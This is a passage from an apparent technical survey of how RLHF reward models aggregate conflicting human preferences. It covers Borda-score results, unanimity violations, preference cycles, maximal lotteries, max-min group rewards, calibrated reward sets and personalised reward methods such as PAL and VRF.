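Now add $\sigma(0) = \tfrac12$ to both sides, as if each answer also competed against itself:

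$$\sum_{b} \sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big) = (m-1)\,B(a) + \tfrac12.$$

The sum on the left now runs over all the answers, so it is the same increasing function of $r(a)$ whichever answer $a$ is. It follows that

$$r(a) > r(a') \iff B(a) > B(a').$$

The fitted reward ranks the answers exactly by their Borda scores. The proof requires a minimum with finite rewards. Siththaranjan and colleagues guarantee one by adding a small penalty for large rewards, which leaves the Borda ranking unchanged.

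The voting rule is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed it in the 18th century. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation for the minimum to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as did Ford in 1957. All of them assumed that the choices follow a Bradley–Terry model, in which case there is no conflict to settle by voting. Anderson and colleagues stated the theorem in nearly its present form in 2009, and Siththaranjan and colleagues extended it to language models and hidden context.

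Siththaranjan and colleagues checked the result in a simulation where answers are numbers between 0 and 1. An answer below 0.8 is worth its own number to everyone, while an answer of 0.8 or more is worth twice its number to half the population and nothing to the other half. The answer 1 then has the highest average value, but its Borda score is only 0.55, compared with about 0.9 for an answer just below 0.8. The learned rewards closely followed the Borda scores, not the average values.

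Real training does not meet these conditions. Many prompts come with only two answers, a single person often judges each pair, and the reward model has to score answers that nobody has compared. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) analyses such differences from ordinary elections and how they affect what well-known voting theorems mean. The Borda theorem is exact for an idealized fit, but only a rough guide to what a large reward model does with sparse data.

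### A majority's favourite that loses

Suppose 60% of annotators rank three answers $y_1, y_2, y_3$ from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them $y_2, y_3, y_1$. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives the same example with five people and three colours. The table shows the share of annotators who prefer the answer in each row to the one in each column, followed by each answer's Borda score and fitted reward (with the reward of $y_3$ set to zero).

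| | over $y_1$ | over $y_2$ | over $y_3$ | Borda score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $y_1$ | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 | 1.24 |
| $y_2$ | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 | 1.55 |
| $y_3$ | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 | 0 |

The fitted reward ranks $y_2$ first and implies that 58% of annotators would choose it over $y_1$, but only 40% do. At $\beta = 0.1$, a policy that initially wrote both equally often would end up writing $y_2$ about 21 times as often as $y_1$.

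Removing $y_3$ leaves only the comparison that $y_1$ wins 60 to 40. The reward for $y_1$ is then higher than the reward for $y_2$ by 0.41, even though no annotator has changed their mind about either response.

The first result may not be a mistake, since everyone ranks $y_2$ first or second, while 40% rank $y_1$ last. A chatbot that has to give everyone the same answer could reasonably give $y_2$. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring broadly acceptable answers over those with narrower but stronger support. The usual criticism is that Borda rewards blandness, because a distinctive answer that some people love and others hate scores badly.

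The dependence on $y_3$ is harder to defend, because the candidate answers are usually whatever a language model wrote. If annotators compare pairs drawn at random from the model's answers, $y_2$ gets the higher reward when $y_3$ makes up more than a fifth of those answers. So a model that writes many paraphrases of $y_3$ can change which of the other two answers scores higher. Halpern and colleagues expect such near-duplicates to be common, since language models tend to produce the same few answers in different words.

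A correction by Procaccia and colleagues weights each answer by how much of the space of possible answers lies closer to it than to any other candidate. Ten paraphrases of the same answer then share roughly the weight of one answer. But the developer has to decide how to measure closeness, and the guarantee assumes that win probabilities change gradually as the wording changes.

That assumption can fail. Both groups rank $y_3$ directly below $y_2$, as they would if $y_3$ were a paraphrase of $y_2$ that everyone recognized as slightly worse. If $y_1$ gets half the weight and the two paraphrases get a quarter each, $y_2$ still wins by 0.575 to 0.55 (counting each answer as tied with itself).

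Annotators can also exploit the rule. If the 60% who prefer $y_1$ falsely report that they like $y_3$ better than $y_2$, the score of $y_2$ falls from 0.7 to 0.4 and $y_1$ wins. Just over a third of them would be enough. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators have an incentive to misreport their preferences to influence the reward model.

How developers prepare the data can also change the winner. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers reduce several people's judgments of a pair to a majority verdict before fitting the reward. This replaces Borda with the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many majority contests they win. Here $y_1$ wins both of its contests and comes first. Taking majority verdicts determines whether a compromise or the majority's favourite wins in this example, though developers may think of it as removing noise.

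### When a reward model overrules everyone

If everyone prefers $a$ to $b$, Borda always ranks $a$ above $b$. Anyone who prefers $b$ to some third answer also prefers $a$ to it, so $a$ does at least as well as $b$ against every other answer, and it also beats $b$. This guarantee requires that each answer's reward can be set independently. A reward model computes its scores from features of the text, so changing the score of one answer changes the scores of others.

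Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, proved that a reward that is a weighted sum of fixed features can reverse a unanimous preference. Their theorem covers the Bradley–Terry loss and a broad class of other convex losses. (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, found an incorrect value in the proof, but say that it can be corrected and the theorem stands.)

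In their example, each answer has two features. Answer $a$ has values $(2,1)$, $b$ has $(1,1)$ and $c$ has $(0,0)$. One group of annotators values both features equally, so it ranks them $a, b, c$. The other group cares only about having less of the first feature, and ranks them $c, b, a$.

Suppose 70% of annotators belong to the first group. Every pair then splits 70 to 30 in the same direction, and the best-fitting rewards put $b$ halfway between $a$ and $c$. Answers $a$ and $b$ differ by one unit of the first feature, while $b$ and $c$ differ by one unit of both features, so the two reward gaps can be equal only if the second feature has a weight of zero. The fitted weight on the first feature is about $0.58$.

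Now suppose each answer has a near-copy, so that the balance among the comparisons stays the same. Let the copy of $c$ be $c' = (-0.01,\, 0.02)$. Both groups prefer $c'$ to $c$, the first group because the features of $c'$ add up to slightly more, and the second group because $c'$ has less of the first feature. But the fitted reward gives almost no weight to the second feature and a positive weight to the first, so it scores $c'$ below $c$. The unanimous comparison has little influence on the fit because $c$ and $c'$ have nearly the same features, so getting their order wrong hardly raises the loss.

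Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) show in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that the failure persists when the reward is more flexible, either a polynomial of any fixed degree or a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width and suitably bounded parameters. But they build each counterexample for a particular kind of reward, and more flexible rewards need more candidate answers, arranged more carefully. The theorem doesn't show that a given large reward model will rank answers contrary to its annotators' preferences on real data, or how often.

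Large groups are also rarely unanimous. Hollender and Kraiczy think the result matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, each of which favours one answer in a comparison. A reward model could then give the higher score to an answer that is worse by every principle its developers wrote down.

There are several ways to avoid the failure, at least when the reward is a weighted sum of features. Ge and colleagues build the ranking from the top down. For each place, they consider the answers that some weighted sum could put there without reversing a unanimous preference, and choose the one that wins the most head-to-head majority votes. This works when a weighted sum can also describe each annotator's own ranking.

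Hollender and Kraiczy keep ordinary training and change the data. Under some further assumptions, unanimity holds if the feature differences between compared answers all have the same length and are spread evenly across all directions. But in the example, the difference between $c$ and $c'$ was tiny.

Nasipuri and colleagues give each answer its own correction and search for weights that keep these corrections small while violating few unanimous or majority preferences. They then discard the corrections, because a correction for one answer doesn't help score a new one. On a dataset that records each annotator's choices, their weights violated 16% fewer of these preferences than weights from an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit.

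### Preferences that run in a circle

Sometimes no reward can agree with every majority. Suppose a third of annotators rank three answers $y_1, y_2, y_3$, a third rank them $y_2, y_3, y_1$, and a third rank them $y_3, y_1, y_2$. Two thirds prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$, two thirds prefer $y_2$ to $y_3$, and two thirds prefer $y_3$ to $y_1$. Each annotator is consistent, but the majority preferences form a Condorcet cycle, and no three numbers can satisfy $r(y_1) > r(y_2) > r(y_3) > r(y_1)$. A Bradley–Terry fit gives all three answers the same reward and predicts an even split on every pair.

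*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) shows that, apart from exact ties, some reward agrees with every majority if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle. Training won't necessarily find that reward. The 60/40 example has no cycle, and rewards of 3, 2 and 1 would agree with every majority, but the Bradley–Terry fit still ranks $y_2$ first.

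How common are cycles? With three answers there are six possible rankings. Liu and colleagues drew the shares of the population holding each one at random, and about 6% of the draws produced a cycle. They also prove that the chance of at least one cycle approaches certainty exponentially fast as the number of answers grows, for any fixed panel of three or more annotators. (*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) describes this as happening when the number of *annotators* grows, which is not what the theorem states.)

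The proof assumes that annotators draw their rankings independently, in one of two ways. Under "impartial culture", every possible ranking is equally likely, as if people had no common standards. Under the Luce model, each answer has a positive weight. An annotator picks a first choice with probability proportional to the weights, then picks a second from the remaining answers in the same way, and so on. The weights must stay within fixed bounds, so no answer can be overwhelmingly better or worse than the others.

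These assumptions make the result less damaging to reward models than it first appears. In the Luce model, an annotator ranks $a$ above $b$ with probability $\lambda_a/(\lambda_a+\lambda_b)$, where $\lambda_a$ and $\lambda_b$ are the two weights. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with rewards $\ln \lambda_a$ and $\ln \lambda_b$, so a single reward describes the underlying population exactly. Impartial culture is the special case in which all the weights are equal. The cycles arise because a small panel judges many answers, some of them nearly tied, so chance decides many of the majorities.

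A population split into groups with opposed values can have preference cycles that no amount of polling removes, as the three equal groups show. The theorem doesn't establish how often that happens, and neither does the 6% figure, because it treats every mixture of rankings as equally likely. A cycle somewhere among hundreds of answers may be harmless if it involves only poor ones.

### Keeping the table of win probabilities

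If a score for each answer loses too much, developers can keep the win probabilities themselves. A maximal lottery is a rule that chooses a probability for each answer instead of one winner. Write the majority margin as $M(a,b) = p(a,b) - p(b,a)$. A lottery $q$ is maximal if, whatever answer $b$ anyone puts up against it,

$$\sum_a q(a)\,M(a,b) \ge 0.$$

So no rival answer beats the lottery on average, and such a lottery always exists. If one answer beats every other by a majority, the lottery picks it every time. In the 60/40 example, that answer is $y_1$, with or without $y_3$.

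When the majorities form a cycle, the lottery mixes answers. In the cycle of three equal groups, each answer gets a probability of one third. Suppose instead that 70% prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$, 60% prefer $y_2$ to $y_3$, and 55% prefer $y_3$ to $y_1$, so the margins are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. With three answers in a cycle, each one's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so $y_1$ gets $2/7$, $y_2$ gets $1/7$ and $y_3$ gets $4/7$. Against $y_1$, for example, the lottery loses $\tfrac17 \times 0.4$ from drawing $y_2$ and gains $\tfrac47 \times 0.1$ from drawing $y_3$, so it breaks even.

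A chatbot can't work through a table of every possible answer. Nash learning from human feedback applies the same idea to whole policies. Developers train a model that takes two answers together and predicts which one people would prefer. They then look for the policy that does best against its strongest opponent:

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x),\; y' \sim \pi'(\cdot \mid x)}\big[p_x(y,y')\big],$$

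where $p_x$ is the win probability for prompt $x$. In practice the policy trains against versions of itself, with a KL penalty on both sides. For a single prompt with a fixed list of answers and no penalty, the solution is a maximal lottery.

Liu and colleagues see this as a way to preserve minority preferences, because the policy keeps producing more than one answer unless some answer beats all the others. They prove that such a winner becomes unlikely as the number of answers grows, but the proof relies on the same assumptions as before. When such a winner exists, Nash learning can treat a minority worse than Borda does. In the 60/40 example, it always produces $y_1$, which 40% of people rank last, while nobody ranks the Borda winner last.

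Nash learning also does not solve every problem with near-duplicates. Exact copies of an answer leave a maximal lottery unchanged, except that they share the original's probability, but Halpern and colleagues point out that slightly different copies can still change it. The win probabilities also come from pooled choices, so a 60% that appears for several pairs could represent the same 60% of people each time or a different majority for each pair. Nash learning does not reduce the table of win probabilities to one score per answer, but it uses the same anonymous data.

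### When the vote and the estimate agree

The argument for a single reward is that all these voting rules give the same result when people largely agree. Suppose everyone shares a reward $r^*$ and differs only by Bradley–Terry noise. Of any two answers, the one with the higher $r^*$ then wins the majority vote and has the higher Borda score, so there are no cycles and the maximal lottery always picks the answer with the highest reward. The fit recovers $r^*$ up to an additive constant, so adding or removing candidates does not change how the others compare.

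People don't have to agree this completely. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fit still ranks answers by their average value to the population if people's deviations from that average are independent from one answer to the next and follow the same distribution for every answer, given a mild condition on the distribution's shape. Such deviations behave like noise, because a person who likes one answer more than most people do is no more likely to feel the same way about the next.

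The theorem stops applying when a trait shifts opinion on some answers but not others. Income does this in the college example, since answers about the Pell Grant divide students by income and most answers don't. In the 60/40 example, people rank $y_1$ either first or last, while their opinions of $y_2$ and $y_3$ vary much less.

So the defence is strongest for questions with a correct answer, which is consistent with the *WorldPM* results. It is weakest for data like Helpful and Harmless, where annotators are known to have received different instructions that favour opposite choices.

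*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* credits Xiao and colleagues (2025) with showing that RLHF respects majorities if a single person labels each comparison. With one label per pair, every observed win probability is 0 or 1, so an answer's Borda score counts the contests it won, as the Copeland rule does. But the "majority" on each pair is then just one annotator's choice. Where the population splits 60 to 40, a randomly chosen annotator sides with the minority 40% of the time.

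Developers can partly check whether the defence holds for their own data. If several people judge each pair and each prompt has at least three answers, the win probabilities implied by the rewards should match the observed ones. In the 60/40 example they don't, since the rewards imply 58% for $y_2$ over $y_1$ and the observed figure is 40%. With only two answers per prompt, an unrestricted fit always passes this check, because some reward difference matches any split exactly.

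## The case for separate reward models for groups or individuals

If people disagree about answers in a consistent way, developers could fit a separate reward model to each group of like-minded people, or even to each person. Every reward would then reflect preferences that somebody holds. However, each model would have less data to train on, because each group or person supplies only part of the comparisons. Researchers try to reduce this problem by using only a few groups, or by having people share most of one model.

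### Groups of annotators

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) divide a population into groups. Group $u$ makes up a share $s_u$ of the population and chooses answer $A$ over $B$ with probability $p_u$. Pooled training sees only the weighted average,

$$p_{\text{pool}} = \sum_u s_u\, p_u.$$

They measure the diversity between two groups by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For a single comparison, this distance is $|p_u - p_v|$. It is 0.61 for the earlier groups, which choose the detailed answer 88% and 27% of the time.

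With two groups, the pooled probability differs from group $u$'s by $(1-s_u)\,|p_u - p_v|$. For groups of equal size, the difference is the 31 percentage points found earlier. If the first group makes up 90% of the population, the difference is 6 points for the first group and 55 points for the second.

Chakraborty and colleagues turn this into a statement about reward models. Take a reward that is a weighted sum of features, with weights $\eta_{\text{pool}}$ for the pooled data and $\eta_u$ for group $u$ alone. Then

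$$\|\eta_{\text{pool}} - \eta_u\| \;\ge\; \frac{\epsilon\,(1-s_u)}{4D},$$

where $D$ is the greatest length that an answer's list of features can have. With two groups, $\epsilon$ is the distance between them. With more, it is positive only if group $u$ is further from some reference group than every other group is. The bound is therefore silent about a group whose preferences lie between two others, which makes sense, because the pooled reward may suit such a group quite well.

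Chakraborty and colleagues also prove a second theorem, about the trained model. A group's "alignment gap" is how much its objective (its reward minus the KL penalty) falls when developers train the policy on the pooled reward instead of the group's own. The theorem, which they call an impossibility result, gives a lower bound on this gap that also rises with $\epsilon$ and with $1-s_u$.

### Sorting annotators and helping the worst-off group

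Datasets rarely record which group an annotator belongs to, so Chakraborty and colleagues infer the groups using expectation-maximisation, a standard method for fitting a mixture model when the source of each observation is unknown.

1. Choose the number of groups and start with one reward model for each.
2. For each annotator, multiply together the probabilities that a reward model gives to all of that person's choices. Assign the annotator to the reward model with the highest product.
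3. Refit each reward model to the choices of the annotators assigned to it.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the groups stop changing.

The method has to know which choices came from the same person, and it needs enough of them. Suppose the two reward models already predict the detailed answer with probabilities of 88% and 27%. An annotator who makes ten such choices goes to the first group after picking the detailed answer at least seven times. Fewer than 3% of either group end up in the wrong place. If everyone makes only one choice, 27% of the second group do. (Whether comparisons determine the groups at all is a further question.)

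The last step is to train one policy for everybody. Chakraborty and colleagues take their objective from the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, which judges a society by its worst-off member:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{u}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,r_u(x,y)\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Each training step identifies the group with the lowest reward under the current policy and adjusts the policy to raise that reward. Which group counts as worst off depends on the zero point of each group's reward, which preference comparisons don't determine.

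### What the experiments found

The small experiment used GPT-2 to write film reviews. In 80% of the comparisons, a sentiment classifier picked the more positive text, and in the other 20% the shorter text was preferred. With a single reward, the trained model wrote very positive reviews that did not meet the minority's preference for brevity. The max-min policy wrote reviews that were positive and short. This is a favourable case because the two preferences were compatible. No policy could write a review that satisfied both groups if one wanted it short and the other wanted it long.

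The larger experiment trained Tulu2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, for three pairs of groups. GPT-4 simulated all the annotators, following a written description of each group's preferences. By the fourth round, expectation-maximisation had assigned every annotator to the correct group.

The table gives a single reward model's accuracy on the first pair of groups, and then how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to the original Tulu2-7B's, averaged over all three pairs.

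| Training | Accuracy, majority | Accuracy, minority | Win rate, majority | Win rate, minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward, groups 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 55.2% | 52.9% |
| One reward, groups 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 56.3% | 48.2% |
| One reward, groups 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 55.0% | 48.0% |
| One reward, groups 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 55.0% | 45.4% |
| Max-min | – | – | 56.6% | 57.2% |

At a 10:1 ratio of majority to minority, the reward model picks the minority's preferred answer less than half the time. An ordinary test, with comparisons drawn from the two groups in the same proportion, would not reveal this, because overall accuracy would be 68.9%, almost the same as the 68.6% with equal groups.

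The max-min policy does much better than the single rewards trained on unequal groups, but its training annotators were evenly divided, so the fair comparison is with the 1:1 row. The minority's win rate there is about four points lower than under the max-min policy. Each win rate is based on 50 prompts, which gives a sampling error of around seven points for one pair of groups and four for the mean of three pairs. The experiment therefore shows clearly that unequal data harm a minority, but it gives only weak evidence that separate rewards do better than balancing the data. Developers can balance the data only when they know who belongs to which group.

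### What the impossibility theorem rules out

The alignment gap compares each group's outcome with what it would get from a model trained for that group alone. The exact solution of the training objective makes the gap easy to calculate. For any policy $\pi$, if $\pi_u$ is the best policy for group $u$ and $F_u$ is that group's objective,

$$F_u(\pi_u) - F_u(\pi) = \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_u).$$

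The gap is zero only if $\pi$ is identical to $\pi_u$, so no single policy, including the max-min policy, can have a gap of zero for two groups with different ideal policies.

With $\beta = 1$ and a starting model that writes both answers equally often, the ideal policy for the group with a reward difference of $+2$ writes the detailed answer 88% of the time. The ideal policy for the group with a difference of $-1$ writes it 27% of the time. The table shows each group's loss under three policies.

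| Policy | Writes the detailed answer | Gap, first group | Gap, second group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward, equal groups | 57% | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Pooled reward, first group 90% | 82% | 0.02 | 0.66 |
| Smallest possible largest gap | 60% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

When the first group makes up 90% of the population, moving from the second row to the third helps one person in ten a good deal but moderately hurts the other nine, and the average gap rises from 0.08 to 0.25. The theorem can't settle whether that trade is worth making, because the answer depends on whether one cares more about the worst-off group or the average.

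A single reward function can still produce the fairer policy, and the theorem does not rule this out. The correspondence between rewards and policies in *Direct Preference Optimization* means that any policy giving some probability to every answer the starting model can write is the best policy for some reward. In this example, a single reward difference of 0.42 produces the policy in the third row. Pooled training does not find it because the logistic loss depends on how many people prefer each answer. Separate reward models are useful here because developers can use them to learn what each group wants before choosing a compromise.

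The printed bound also overstates the gap between groups that differ only slightly. The bound is proportional to $\epsilon(1-s_u)$, but the proof sketch starts from a squared difference in rewards, and the KL divergence between two nearby policies also shrinks with the square of their difference. Halving the difference between two groups therefore reduces the gap to roughly a quarter.

### Matching vote shares without knowing who voted

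Many datasets don't record which choices came from the same person, so developers can't sort annotators into groups. Groups may also be the wrong unit, since people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply, and a person's preferences may change with the subject. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) therefore look for a small set of reward functions that reproduces how people voted, without needing to know who cast each vote.

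Each reward function $r_j$ has a weight $\alpha_j$, and the weights add up to one. In any comparison, each function casts its whole weight for the answer it scores higher:

$$\hat p(x,y_1,y_2) = \sum_{j=1}^{k}\alpha_j\,\mathbf{1}\big[r_j(x,y_1) > r_j(x,y_2)\big].$$

The set is pairwise calibrated to within $\varepsilon$ if the average squared difference between $\hat p$ and the true share of people who prefer $y_1$ is at most $\varepsilon$. Unlike a single reward, three rewards with equal weights can match the Condorcet cycle exactly. Each reward represents one of the three rankings, so each majority preference gets two thirds of the weight.

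A small set of reward functions can approximate how a population's preferences are split. Suppose we pick $k$ people at random and use each person's own reward function. If a share $p$ of the population prefers $y_1$, the expected squared error in the set's estimate of $p$ is $p(1-p)/k$, which is at most $1/(4k)$. So some set of 25 reward functions has an average squared error of at most 0.01, however many people and possible answers there are. Halpern and colleagues also prove that no efficient algorithm can always find a perfectly calibrated set unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. This holds even for a single prompt with exact vote shares known.

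In practice, the procedure trains the reward models one at a time. The first learns to predict the share of annotators who chose each answer, rather than just the majority choice. Each later model learns to predict the error left by the earlier ones. After adding each model, the procedure recalculates all the weights.

They tried this on four datasets with several judgments per comparison, using up to eight reward models based on Llama-3-8B. The last column gives the average share of annotators who sided with the majority.

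| Dataset | Comparisons | Judgments per comparison | Average majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | 4.0 | 63% |
| PersonalLLM | 263,256 | 10 | 76% |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | 3.5 | 74% |
| Reddit TL;DR | 3,217 | 7.56 | 84% |

People made the judgments in three of the datasets, but those in PersonalLLM come from the scores of other reward models.

On every dataset, two to four rewards matched the vote shares on unseen prompts better than any single ranking could, and the improvement levelled off at around six rewards. A single ranking has to give one answer the whole vote, so when people split 70/30, its squared error is at least $0.3^2 = 0.09$. The vote share among three randomly chosen people would have an expected squared error of $0.21/3 = 0.07$.

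Halpern and colleagues also had each member of each set rank 100 answers to each of 50 new prompts. The members' rankings were clearly distinct, least so for Reddit TL;DR. This alone doesn't mean that the members correspond to real points of view. A reward model trained on the errors of earlier ones will differ from them by construction, and some of those errors are noise. With four annotators and a true split of 70/30, chance variation in the observed share adds about 0.05 to the squared error.

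### What a single reward still misses

The floor of 0.09 applies only when developers use a reward to rank answers. A Bradley–Terry reward model with a reward difference of 0.85 predicts that 70% of people will choose $A$, so its error on that comparison is zero. An error below 0.09 therefore doesn't show that several rewards predict votes better than one ordinary reward model whose rewards are converted to probabilities.

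A single reward has limits that several rewards avoid. It can match every vote share only if the shares follow the Bradley–Terry formula, which they didn't in the earlier 60/40 example or in the cycle.

A single Bradley–Terry reward model also can't represent which people agree with each other. Suppose 70% of people prefer a formal answer to one prompt, and 70% prefer a formal answer to another. The same 30% might want casual answers to both, in which case a second, casual model would suit them well. Or the dissenters might be different people each time, so that only 40% want formal answers to both and nobody wants casual answers to both. In either case, the model predicts a 70% preference for the formal answer to each prompt.

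Each set of rewards implies a particular pattern of agreement among people. Two rewards with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 describe the first population, and three with weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 describe the second, but anonymous vote shares fit both descriptions equally well. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many mixtures of people could have produced the same votes, and they accept any set of rewards that matches those votes. Their method can therefore represent a pattern of agreement, but it cannot determine whether that pattern is correct.

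A single reward and a calibrated set differ most in practice when developers optimise a policy. In the earlier example, a policy trained against a single reward reproduces the 70/30 split if $\beta = 1$ and the starting model wrote both answers equally often, but it writes $A$ almost every time at $\beta = 0.1$. Even at $\beta = 1$, if the starting model wrote $A$ four times as often as $B$, the trained policy writes $A$ about 90% of the time. With a calibrated set, developers train a separate policy for each reward and draw one at random in proportion to the weights. When $\beta$ is small, each policy almost always writes the answer its reward favours, so 70% of the answers are still $A$.

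But a system that gives answers in proportion to how many users prefer them can satisfy fewer users than one that always gives the majority's answer. If 70% of users want $A$, and the system shows $A$ to a random 70% of users and the other answer to the rest, only $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 58\%$ get the answer they wanted, while showing everyone $A$ would satisfy 70%. Random selection is useful where variety matters, as in creative writing. Halpern and colleagues also suggest showing users several answers, or choosing a policy to fit a preference that a user has stated. If users don't state their preferences, a system has to learn about each of them to give them the answer they want.

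### Common features with personal weights

A full reward model for each person would need far more comparisons than anyone is likely to provide. The intermediate position is that people care about the same things in different proportions, as in the earlier example of detail and brevity. Each person's reward is then a personal weighting of common features,

$$r_u(x,y) = \eta_u^\top \phi(x,y).$$

Everyone's comparisons help to learn the features $\phi$, and a new user's comparisons only have to determine the few numbers in $\eta_u$.

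The features can come from different places. *FaST* (2025) first discovers a list of features, builds a fixed reward model for each one, and learns nothing about a user except the weights. In *PAL*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) learn the features from the comparisons themselves and use the idea of an ideal point, which the psychologist Clyde Coombs introduced in 1950. Each answer has a position in a space that everyone shares, and each person has a favourite position $a_u$. People prefer whichever answer lies closer to their own:

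$$P_u(A \succ B) = h\big(\|f(B)-a_u\|^2 - \|f(A)-a_u\|^2\big),$$

where $f$ maps an answer to its position and $h$ is an increasing function such as the logistic. This can describe somebody who likes answers of medium length and dislikes both very short and very long ones.

Expanding the squares shows why this is a model with common features:

$$-\|f(y)-a_u\|^2 = -\|f(y)\|^2 + 2\,a_u^\top f(y) - \|a_u\|^2.$$

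The first term is the same for everyone, the second is a personal weighting of common features, and the third doesn't depend on the answer. A second version of PAL replaces the fixed point with a favourite direction that depends on the prompt.

PAL further reduces the data needed by placing each person at a weighted average of $K$ prototypes. If there are two prototypes, with ideal lengths of 50 and 200 words, someone halfway between them wants 125 words. No weighting can represent a person who wants 300 words, because 300 is outside the range. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

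The PAL paper proves that the number of comparisons needed from each person grows with the number of prototypes rather than the much larger number of features, provided that the number of people is at least on the order of the square of the number of features. For LLaMA 7B, which has 4,096 features, that would be about 17 million people, compared with 1,500 in PRISM. This condition is sufficient but may not be necessary, and PAL works with far fewer people in experiments.

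PAL's most striking result comes from a version of Reddit TL;DR with two artificial groups, a majority that always prefers the longer summary and a minority that always prefers the shorter one. The table gives accuracy for people in the training data and for new people who each gave PAL ten comparisons.

| Method | Known people | New people |
|---|---|---|
| Direct Preference Optimization, not personalised | 58.9% | 55.4% |
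| Personalised, separate settings for each person | 91.0% | 55.3% |
| PAL, small version | 79.5% | 74.7% |
| PAL, large version | 92.8% | 91.6% |

A single reward model cannot do well when groups give exactly opposite labels to similar pairs. Chen and colleagues tested PAL, which learns from a few choices which group a new person belongs to. In one experiment, they tinted pictures red or blue and simulated two groups, one that preferred red and one that preferred blue. PAL reached 95.2% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for a model with a single reward.

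PAL's improvement on real choices between pictures, without the added tints, doesn't depend on personal differences. PAL scored 70.5% on Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of people's choices between generated images, compared with 68.0% for the best earlier model. But it could beat that model with only one prototype, which gives everyone the same reward. Chen and colleagues suspect that strict instructions make annotators' choices in such datasets more alike, because people judge by the rubric instead of their own preferences.

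### Learning a new person's weights from a few choices

Later work tries to learn more from the few comparisons a new user provides. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) learns a common starting point for the weights that works well for most people after a small adjustment. *P-GenRM* (2026) clusters descriptions of users' preferences into prototypes and uses them to infer preferences that a new user's sparse feedback doesn't show.

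*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) presents VRF, a method that accounts for how much the system knows about each user. VRF represents a user by a probability distribution that is wide when the user has made few choices and narrower when they have made more. It weights a set of shared reward functions by how closely they match this distribution. During training, a comparison counts for less if the user's weight is spread over reward functions that disagree about it.

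VRF was compared with a common Bradley–Terry reward and with earlier personalised methods, including VPL and LoRe. The table averages accuracy on known and new people. PersonalLLM's users are simulated, and its column shows the setting in which those users differ most.

| Method | PersonalLLM | Reddit TL;DR | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| One common reward | 90.4% | 60.9% | 60.1% |
| VPL | 86.6% | 57.7% | 59.2% |
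| PAL | 89.0% | 61.2% | 60.8% |
| LoRe | 89.0% | 61.7% | 60.0% |
| VRF | 95.3% | 62.9% | 61.8% |

The common reward beats the personalised methods VPL, PAL and LoRe on PersonalLLM, a dataset built to test personalisation. Another personalised method, PReF, scored 94.4% on that dataset for people it had trained on but only 81.1% for new people. VRF, however, beats the common reward in every comparison, by 4.9 points with simulated users and by 1.7 points with real users on PRISM.

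Some of VRF's gain on PRISM may have little to do with learning individual users' preferences. Its lead over PAL is largest, at 1.9 points, when each new user has supplied only one comparison, which can't reveal much about that user. A better model of the preferences people share would produce the same pattern. When Lee and colleagues replaced VRF's special loss with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, its accuracy on PRISM fell to 58.2%, below that of the common reward.

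All these methods learn from comparisons labelled with who made them. In *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026) instead learn common features from anonymous choices. They subtract the representation of each rejected option from that of the chosen one, and use principal component analysis to find the directions along which these differences vary most. A new user then answers some questions, and the method gives the most weight to the directions that best predict the answers.

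Anonymous data can supply features even where it can't identify groups. However, the directions with the most variation aren't necessarily the ones people disagree about. If the options in a dataset vary widely in length, length will appear as a major direction even if nobody cares about it. Kalra and colleagues tested the method on simulated driving and robot tasks with several built-in objectives, so it's still unclear how useful it is for language models.

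### Testing the personal part on its own

The comparisons above mix two possible benefits, a better common reward and knowledge of individual preferences. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) separates them by splitting each person's weights into a common part and a personal deviation, $\eta_u = \bar\eta + \delta_u$, and fitting both together. It then sets every deviation to zero and measures how much accuracy falls.

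Penalizing the size of the deviations adds the condition missing from Zeng and colleagues' decomposition. With the settings used in most of the analysis, this penalty makes the common reward almost exactly the average of everyone's rewards.

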